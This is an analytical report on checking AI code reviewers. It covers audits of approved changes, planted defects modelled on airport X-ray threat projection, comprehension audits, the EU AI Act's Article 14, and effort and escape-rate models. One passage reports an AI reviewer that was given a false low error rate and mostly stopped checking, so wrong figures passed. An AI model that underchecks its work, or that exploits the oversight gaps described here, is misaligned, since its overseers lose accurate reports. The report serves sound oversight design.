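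| Defects found in 301 audited changes | Observed rate | Rate divided by 0.7 | Upper limit at 95% confidence, divided by 0.7 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 5.6% |

If the AI reviewer catches four defects in five, as in the example, auditing seven batches should find two or three missed defects. If it catches only half, the audit should find about six. Under the earlier rule, that difference decided whether reading approved changes was clearly wasteful or roughly break-even, so seven batches can inform the decision, though chance will sometimes make the two cases hard to tell apart. The audit also gives a rough estimate of recall. Two defects in 301 changes imply that the reviewer missed about 8 defects per batch and flagged 40, a recall of 83%. At the upper limit of 3.0%, recall would be only about 61%.

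These estimates require a random sample, because auditors who pick changes that look interesting will get a different rate. Auditors also shouldn't know that the AI reviewer approved every change they are checking, because an approval can make them less likely to call something a defect. Mixing in flagged changes and hiding all the verdicts avoids this. If the team replaces the AI model halfway through the seven batches, the pooled result combines the two models' rates and doesn't estimate either one.

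An audit of this size measures the defect rate but offers little protection. On average, it finds about 0.35 of the ten missed defects in each batch and leaves the rest in place, unless the team searches for the same mistake elsewhere after each find. A team that wants more protection can check every approved change to the login page and sample the rest, as long as it calculates the defect rate for each group separately.

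### False threats in airport X-ray images

Audits find real defects too slowly to show how well people are checking. Planted errors supply many more test cases. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed it in 1964 for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Airports now plant fictional threats on a large scale, a practice called threat image projection. Software inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag's image again with the fictional threat removed. If not, staff inspect the bag further. The system records each hit and miss, and under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls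 below a set minimum must retrain.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Screeners with higher scores also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The scores therefore measure a real skill, but measuring it reliably takes many trials per person. About 100 projected threats gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the threats were hard enough for screeners to miss more than 10% of them. At that reliability, 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners and the rest is chance. For decisions about individuals, such as retraining, experts recommend at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9, which take about 170 and 390 projected threats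 respectively by the standard formula that Buser and colleagues used.

The airport data show which screeners detect more, but not whether projection itself improves detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this in laboratory experiments. Students searched for a T among Ls, with a T on only 10% of ordinary trials. Adding trials with known answers and feedback raised detection on the ordinary trials, with no measurable rise in false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

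The benefit was limited to the kind of target planted. When people searched for both Ts and Os but the planted targets were all of one kind, they got no better at detecting the other. Eye tracking showed that people did not examine more items when targets were planted, but they looked first at items that resembled the target planted most often, which may explain the result. A team that planted only off-by-one errors might likewise teach its readers to find off-by-one errors but leave them no better at finding security flaws.

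*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives a less favourable result. Its two experiments compared a single reader who saw many planted targets with two readers who saw none, at about the same total workload. Planting raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, far above the rate airports use. Hits and false alarms both rose, and neither experiment gave convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from non-targets. Each experiment had only seven pairs of readers, so it could have missed a modest gain. If planting mainly makes people readier to report a problem, it is still useful where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

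### Planting defects in agent output

In the example, planting 26 defects among the 865 approvals would raise the share of defective changes a reader sees from 1.2% to 4%, close to the 5% before any AI review. It would also give the team 26 test results per batch, compared with the 0.35 real defects the audit finds. But the team can't use planted defects to estimate how many real ones exist, so it still needs the audit. Planting defects in the audit sample would also let the team roughly measure the auditors' detection rate instead of assuming it is 70%. If auditors found 35 of 50 planted defects, their true detection rate could be from about 56% to 81%.

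Planting defects before the AI reviewer runs tests the whole review chain, but a reviewer with 80% recall would flag about 40 of 50 planted defects, so only about ten would reach a reader with an approval. If the team plants defects after approval, all of them test the reader, but many may be defects the AI reviewer would have caught, so they could be easier to spot than the real ones it misses. A compromise is to run the AI reviewer on the altered changes and use only those it approves. In a filter design, nobody but the auditors reads approved changes, so planted defects test only the AI reviewer and the auditors.

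Planted threats are hard to make realistic, even for airports. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images with projected threats and judged 34% unrealistic, because the threat looked wrongly placed or was somewhere no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inside bags. Screeners at the airport studied detected 88% of projected threats, which probably overstates how many real ones they would find. Some may also learn to look for signs of projection instead of threats.

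Code offers similar clues that an error was planted, such as an edit in a different style from the rest of the change or a file unrelated to the task. Past bugs that reviewers missed are probably the best errors to plant. The team should replace them regularly, as the airport in Buser and colleagues' study did with at least 10% of its images each year.

Unlike a bomb image projected onto a screener's display, a planted defect can reach users if someone merges it, so the team should put it only in a review copy that the system cannot merge. As soon as the reader decides, the system should reveal the defect, remove it and ask for a decision on the original change, just as screeners re-examine the bag. The team also needs an automatic check that blocks any merge containing a registered planted defect. Finally, the team must keep the review copies away from coding agents, which might reuse the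 faulty code elsewhere.

Individual scores are less practical in software. If 3% of changes contain planted defects, a developer who reads ten changes a day would take well over a working year to encounter 100 of them. Most teams could score only the group, which also gives people less reason to see the test as a trap.

### Rotation, streak checks and workload limits

American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports that the consultant Leigh Coney recommends planting errors in AI output and sharing the results anonymously. He also suggests rotating reviews among teams and naming a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for mistakes in checking. The article gives no test results for any of these measures.

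Rotating reviewers could plausibly help because reviewers approved agents' pull requests more often as their own experience grew. A newcomer has had less time to get used to a particular agent, but also knows less about the project. That knowledge can matter because fewer than a quarter of the bugs in the private codebases that Yang and colleagues studied were visible in the changed lines. A team could plant defects to compare newcomers with regular reviewers before committing to rotation.

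A streak check responds to a long run of approvals, for instance by asking a colleague to repeat the latest review. How suspicious a run is depends on the defect rate. Suppose a careful reader finds 70% of defects and never rejects sound work. If no AI has reviewed the changes and 5% are defective, this reader would approve 100 in a row only about 3% of the time. If the AI reviewer has already approved the changes, so that fewer are defective, the figure is about 44%, and a run would have to reach roughly 370 approvals before its probability fell to 5%. Planting a defect during the run tests the reader's attention more directly, but any gain in attention may be short. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that the effect of a burst of frequent targets wears off over a few dozen trials.

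Limits on workload have better support, at least for visual inspection. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of projected threats in which screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes under high workload and fell faster as the shift went on. Breaks can restore performance. At the airport in Buser and colleagues' study, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes. Code reviewers work more slowly and need time to understand a change, so those intervals are a poor guide for them. A team could set its own limit by comparing how many planted defects people find early and late in a session.

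### Comprehension audits

People may also approve work they do not understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a test for this at companies developing the most advanced AI. Independent auditors would choose and study a piece of work, such as a new training method, which may span many pull requests. They would then call the people responsible for it to a meeting at short notice, much like an oral examination.

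The people must explain the design, what the code does, why they made the main choices and how the work can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to produce answers. At least one person must understand each important aspect, though nobody has to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field knows. If they fail, the company pauses every release that depends on the work until they can explain what they missed. After repeated failures, the whole unit's permission to release is suspended, but individuals face no punishment.

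The sample size is calculated as in a defect audit. If teams could not explain a quarter of their work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they could not explain 5% of it, the same chance would require 90 audits. Auditors could also look for warning signs, such as fewer human comments. In public AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests fell to 36% of their early 2024 level by June 2026. Comments also fell, to 46%, on pull requests with no detected AI use, so the figures do not show how much of the decline, if any, AI caused.

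Nobody has yet tried the full procedure at an AI company, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading standards are immature. Failing the audit is more informative than passing it, because people who cannot explain the work had little basis for approving it. Passing would not prove that people catch defects, since a developer can explain a billing function well and still overlook that it ignores refunds. Expecting an audit might also make people check more. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. In the later fact-checking study, a bonus for accuracy did not prevent over-reliance, so the effect may depend on having to explain a decision to someone.

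### Loss of reviewing skill

Audits work only while some people can still review well. Under the filter in the example, people see 135 of the 1,000 changes, and the AI reviewer has already caught every real defect among them. They get no practice at finding what it misses, and they see few ordinary sound changes for comparison. Confidence routing also gives them difficult cases rather than a typical mix. In the Codex snapshot, a user would have judged only three of 10,000 actions.

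Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers who were learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, and did not make them significantly more efficient on average. The experiments are evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring review skills, but they do not show how quickly experienced reviewers lose them.

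*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports that airport screeners need recurrent computer-based training to maintain their detection performance, and international regulations require it. On a software team, auditing the 43 changes in each batch could give developers similar practice on ordinary work, especially if they take turns as auditors and read the changes without AI help. Planted defects would add feedback that developers seldom get when they miss real ones. It is an open question whether this would be enough practice, but a team could track it by comparing detection rates from one quarter to the next.

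### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law addresses automation bias by requiring awareness of it rather than measurement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to stay aware that they may rely on the system's output automatically or too much, to override that output, and to stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

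Under amendments that the European Union adopted in 2026, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under it only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An AI reviewer for ordinary code changes would usually fall outside both categories.

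*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers neglects how design and working context cause automation bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. The fact-checkers in the experiments over-relied on the AI despite repeated warnings that it could be wrong, which is a further reason to doubt the requirement. An organisation could plant errors to test whether its overseers' awareness changes what they catch, but Article 14 does not expressly require this.

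## When the combination saves human effort

Audits and planted errors tell a team how often its AI reviewer and its readers miss defects. With those figures, the team can work out whether the combination saves effort. The human time for a batch of changes is

human minutes = items sent to people × minutes per item + approvals audited × minutes per audit + upkeep.

Upkeep covers work such as testing thresholds, writing instructions for the AI reviewer and rechecking it after a model upgrade.

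Time saved means little without the number of escaped defects, since a team that reviewed nothing would save the most time. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) proposes reporting the time saved beside the number of extra defects that escape. Dividing the time by the number of defects gives a break-even point. If dealing with an escaped defect takes longer than that, the faster method loses time overall. Lijo applies this to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task it handled badly. They took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those working without it, but only 60.0% got the right answer, compared with 84.5%. Using the AI therefore saved time overall only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

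### Four ways to review 1,000 changes

In the example, 50 of the 1,000 changes are defective. The AI reviewer flags 135 changes, of which 40 are defective. Suppose a human reviewer spends 20 minutes on an ordinary read and finds 70% of defects. On a flagged change, the reviewer spends 30 minutes and finds 90%, because the flag points to the problem. In a five-minute skim, the reviewer finds 10%. These figures are illustrative, and the table leaves out upkeep.

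| Method | Minutes on flagged changes | Minutes on other changes | Total minutes | Escaped defects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full human review without AI | – | 20,000 | 20,000 | 15 |
| Advisory, people read every approved change | 4,050 | 17,300 | 21,350 | 7 |
| Advisory, people skim approved changes | 4,050 | 4,325 | 8,375 | 13 |
| Filter, people audit 5% of approved changes | 4,050 | 865 | 4,915 | 13.7 |

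The filter takes 75% less time than full human review and lets slightly fewer defects through. The AI reviewer flags 80% of the defects and people confirm 90% of those, so together they catch 72%, and the audit catches a few more. People reviewing everything on their own catch 70%.

The advisory design with full reading takes longer than having no AI reviewer, but it reduces escapes from 15 to 7. The added time fits the code-review experiment by Tufano and colleagues, in which even a complete AI review saved developers no time. Compared with the filter, full reading takes 16,435 more minutes and prevents 6.65 more escapes, so it is better only if an escape leads to more than about 2,470 minutes of lost time. This matches the earlier threshold for reading a single approved change.

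Skimming takes 70% more time than the filter and catches less than one more defect, which works out to about 5,300 minutes per additional defect. If a defect is harmful enough to justify that, full reading is a better use of time, so on these figures skimming is never the best choice.

That conclusion depends on the 10% figure. The earlier three-minute skim, which found 30% of defects, would prevent one escape for about every 650 extra minutes, which would be worthwhile for many teams. A team can plant defects to measure how many its reviewers catch when they skim. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, people blocked only 5% of those the classifier had allowed. A team that adopts an advisory design expecting 7 escapes may therefore get 13.

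The team can also start from the number of escapes it will accept. To get down to 10, it would need to read all the flagged changes and a random 57% of the approved ones. That takes about 13,900 minutes, 30% less than full human review, with a third fewer escapes. If the team can tell which approved changes are riskiest, it can read those first and reach 10 sooner.

Upkeep reduces savings most for small teams. Fully checking 300 changes to test a threshold takes 6,000 minutes, which is more than a whole batch takes with the filter. A team that handles ten batches between model upgrades can spread this time across them, at 600 minutes per batch, but a team that handles only one batch spends all 6,000 minutes on it, and its saving falls from 75% to 45%.

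Lijo points out that a team should stop auditing only after enough clean audits to show that further audits no longer save time. If a defect that escapes review adds 1,000 minutes of work, a 20-minute audit saves time on average when more than 2% of audits find a defect. Ruling out a rate above 2% with 95% confidence takes about 150 clean audits, or 3,000 minutes. If an escaped defect adds 10,000 minutes, the team needs about 1,500 clean audits, or 30,000 minutes, which is 1.5 times as long as full human review of the batch.

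### Where the saving disappears

The next table varies one assumption at a time. Full human review takes 20,000 minutes in every row.

| Change to the example | Minutes with the filter | Escapes with the filter | Escapes with full human review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4,915 | 13.7 | 15 |
| Recall falls to 50% | 4,480 | 26.6 | 15 |
| AI reviewer flags half of the sound changes | 15,935 | 13.7 | 15 |
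| 1% of changes are defective | 4,103 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 20% of changes are defective | 7,960 | 54.6 | 60 |

Lower recall reduces review time because people have fewer flags to check, so a team that tracked only its hours would mistake it for an improvement. Once recall drops below about 77%, the filter lets through more defects than full human review. At 50%, it saves 15,520 minutes but lets through 11.6 more defects, so it is worthwhile only if preventing a defect is worth less than about 1,340 minutes of human time.

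Current AI reviewers may catch fewer than 77% of defects in difficult work. The best reviewer Yang and colleagues tested caught 71.9% of known bugs in public projects, up from 47.7% for a model five months older. At that rate, about 17 defects would escape in the example.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) set a harder test in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, giving Claude reviewers 90 agent-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. All had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but the researchers judged 55 of them wrong, mostly because the patches failed stricter tests. At high effort, a setting that lets the model do more work before it answers, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% of the correct ones. If 16.7% of incoming patches are wrong, as in the benchmark's Django data, 91% of the patches this reviewer accepts are correct, compared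 with 83% before review.

With those rates, the filter would save about 15,000 minutes per 1,000 patches and let through about 32 more wrong ones than full human review. It would save time overall only if each extra wrong patch took less than about 460 minutes to deal with, roughly one working day. This assumes that people would catch 70% of the wrong patches, but in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed only 39% of the defects that automatic checks had missed. If people caught fewer than half of the wrong patches, the filter would do at least as well as full human review. The 45% may also understate the AI's performance, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked.

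Raising the AI reviewer's effort setting can improve recall somewhat for little money. At medium effort, Opus 5.5 caught 11 more wrong patches than at low effort, at about $0.41 per extra catch and with no extra false alarms. High effort caught only one more than medium, for $2.30. In the example, a person reading approved changes takes 2,471 minutes to find one defect, so a team should try the higher setting before it assigns more readers. Even at high effort, reviewing 1,000 patches like these would cost only about $120. Yang and colleagues found that prompts encouraging the reviewer to explore the codebase improved detection by up to 5.8% and raised the price of a review by 10%.

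Better recall may save time without reducing the share of defective work that gets through. In Lijo's mathematical model, people who know the AI's error rate check only as long as it is worthwhile. As the AI improves, they check less, and the share of work that gets through with a defect stays the same until the AI is good enough to need no checking. People who overestimate the AI finish sooner and let more errors through. With Lijo's illustrative figures, someone who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of checking per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall.

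Lijo tested the second prediction on an AI reviewer that checked financial figures in short briefs, 30% of which contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, no errors got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. The test involved no people, but a team that overestimates its AI reviewer's recall could also check too little.

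If low precision leads the AI reviewer to flag about two-thirds of all changes, the filter no longer saves time, because checking a flagged change takes 30 minutes and an ordinary read takes 20. Fatigue could cause a different problem at a much lower flag rate. If wrong flags make people less careful, and the share of correct flags they confirm falls from 90% to below 87%, the filter lets through more defects than full human review. A team can see the extra minutes on its timesheets, but it would need to plant many defects to detect a drop of three percentage points.

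When defects are rare, full human review would not be worth doing, so it is no longer a useful comparison. If each escaped defect takes up 1,000 minutes and fewer than about 0.55% of changes are defective, even the filter takes more time than it saves, and the team would do better to review nothing. When more than about 12% are defective, enough defects remain among the approved changes that reading all of those changes saves time overall. The Django patches would be above 12%.

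### Cheaper review brings more changes

These calculations all assume 1,000 changes, but an AI reviewer can affect how many arrive. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied this after GitHub introduced Copilot code review in early 2025. They followed maintainers, the people who review and merge changes, in public Python projects over two years, and compared how work changed for the 689 who started using Copilot and the 1,902 who did not.

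After adopting Copilot, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more comments on each. Some of the extra comments may be Copilot's own, but somebody still has to read them. Human-written pull requests jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level, while pull requests from bots kept rising. Most of these bots follow fixed rules to make routine changes. Only 13 of the 119 bots were AI agents, so the pattern could differ in projects where agents write most of the code.

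Xu and colleagues also measured how quickly pull requests merged. At any given moment, human-written pull requests that Copilot had reviewed were about 4% more likely to merge than those it had not reviewed. Among bot-written pull requests, the reviewed ones were about 21% less likely to merge. Copilot's advantage shrank as changes got larger. These figures are weak evidence about effort, because pull requests spend most of their time waiting.

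The study was not randomised, so the extra work may not be an effect of Copilot. Maintainers may switch it on because they expect a busy period. Xu and colleagues think the tool itself attracts submissions, because contributors can count on fast and predictable feedback. An author who would once have polished a change before asking a colleague to read it can now submit a rough version and let Copilot find the problems.

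Part of the increase may come from people splitting the same work into smaller pull requests. After adoption, human-written pull requests added 14% fewer lines each and touched 34% fewer files. Taken at face value, 8% more human-written pull requests, each 14% smaller, contain slightly less new code in total. Small changes are easier to review, so 10% more pull requests do not necessarily require 10% more reading.

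In the example, 10% more changes would add only about 490 minutes to the filter's time, but would raise the number of escaped defects from 13.7 to 15, the same number as with full human review of the original 1,000 changes. The filter would take 20,000 minutes only if the number of changes slightly more than quadrupled, and about 56 defects would then escape. The rate per change would still be lower than with full human review, and the extra changes might be well worth having, but someone would have to repair all 56 defects.

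In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 68% of the developers who answered said AI had made their reviewing faster, and 11% said slower. Yet those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who had never used it. Newman and colleagues suggest that a heavy load drives people to adopt the tools. Another possible explanation is that faster reviewing attracts more changes, so each review takes less time but the queue stays as long as before.

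### A company that doubled its output

Agents can increase the number of changes far more than easier review does. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had helped write about 90% of the pull requests, and each active developer was opening 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Total volume had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

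The company handled much of the growth with AI review. The table converts the percentages reported by He and colleagues into approximate counts, assuming an initial 1,000 pull requests.

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| All pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 390 (39%) | 650 (21%) |
| A person reviewed without commenting | 500 (50%) | 1,460 (47%) |
| No human review | 110 (11%) | 990 (32%) |
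| AI review, with or without a person | 190 (19%) | 2,600 (84%) |

The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, but the total number that people reviewed more than doubled. The AI reviewer helped the company merge more code but did not save reviewers time. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, by contrast, AI cut radiologists' reading by 44%, and the number of women to screen did not grow in response.

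Most of the additional human reviews contained no comment. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This pattern looks like the skimming row in the first table, although comments are an imperfect measure of how closely people read.

Pull requests that did receive human comments took longer to merge. Before the rise in volume, 90% of them merged within about 63 hours of the first commit. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more changes merged without human comments.

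The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work stayed roughly flat, declining slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reverts miss many defects, incidents and declines in maintainability. Because there were three times as many pull requests, a flat share also means about three times as many reverts.

Developers often repair a defect with a new change instead of undoing the old one, especially when an agent can write the repair. He and colleagues estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the fixes addressed old defects or new ones. They found that after merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix within two weeks than to open a new feature, but that test misses fixes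 by other people and defects that take longer to appear.

The revert share would also change very little if reviewing got worse. Suppose 2% of a company's pull requests are reverts, for all sorts of reasons, and one escaped defect in ten leads to a revert. If escaped defects doubled from 15 to 30 per 1,000 changes, the share would rise from 2% to 2.15%, which few managers would notice. A random audit of approved changes would measure the increase in escaped defects more directly.

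### Who does the remaining work

The effort model adds up minutes regardless of who spends them. In the example, reviewers using the filter spend 4,915 minutes. If each escaped defect takes up 1,000 minutes, the 13.7 escapes add another 13,650, mostly for the people who run the software or change it later. A reviewing team that reported only its own hours would leave out almost three-quarters of the total.

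Work also moves from authors to reviewers. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, and 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. One objected to a change if it "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Rahman and colleagues use "reviewability debt" for the work a reviewer inherits when a pull request looks finished but nobody has explained its purpose, tested it properly or agreed to maintain it. An AI reviewer can reduce this debt by running tests, but it cannot make anyone responsible for the code.

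Reviewers say they protect their time by postponing or skipping some pull requests. In the survey, 65% said they were more likely to do this when an AI-written pull request had a vague, generic description, and 51% when it was very large and the author had not divided it up. Only 19% applied the same entry criteria regardless of who or what wrote the code. Such rules save reviewers time by making authors do more of the preparation. They can also delay useful work from newcomers, though most respondents would rather ask a newcomer for evidence of understanding than close the pull request.

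Reviewers are also changing how they spend their time. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 respondents ranked eight reviewing activities by the time each took. For AI-written pull requests, running the code moved up by about one place on average, and writing feedback moved down by almost as much. The rankings can't show whether total review time rose, but they suggest that a team should time its reviews of agent-written changes before relying on a figure such as 20 minutes.

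In the survey by Newman and colleagues, the most popular general remedy was to expect authors to check their own changes before submitting them, either by hand or with an AI reviewer. This saves effort only if it removes enough defects. If authors spent five minutes checking each of the 1,000 changes, that would take 5,000 minutes, more than the filter takes. If it halved the share of defective changes, reviewers would save about 500 minutes and 6.8 fewer defects would escape. The checking would then be worthwhile if preventing each escape were worth more than about 660 minutes. If authors only had an agent write a more convincing description, reviewers would have more to read and as many defects to find.

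Limits on submissions reduce the volume directly. Of the 171 respondents who proposed a usable rule for AI-written pull requests, about 18% wanted some control on the queue, such as a cap on how many each contributor can have open. A cap gives contributors a reason to submit their best changes first, and it may affect relatively few people. In the public AI research projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, AI-assisted pull requests were less likely than others to get a human review, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted each contributor equally. Among the contributors they call "fleet operators", the share of pull requests with a human review fell below 30%.

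The load can also change how well people review. Agarwal and colleagues found practitioners arguing that motivation falls as reviewing takes up more of the working day. Newman and colleagues report that 56% of developers felt more mentally drained by code review than before AI-assisted coding, while 24% disagreed. If tired reviewers in the example confirmed 80% of the correct flags instead of 90%, the filter would still take 4,915 minutes, but four more defects would escape. That would bring the total to nearly 18, compared with 15 under full human review.
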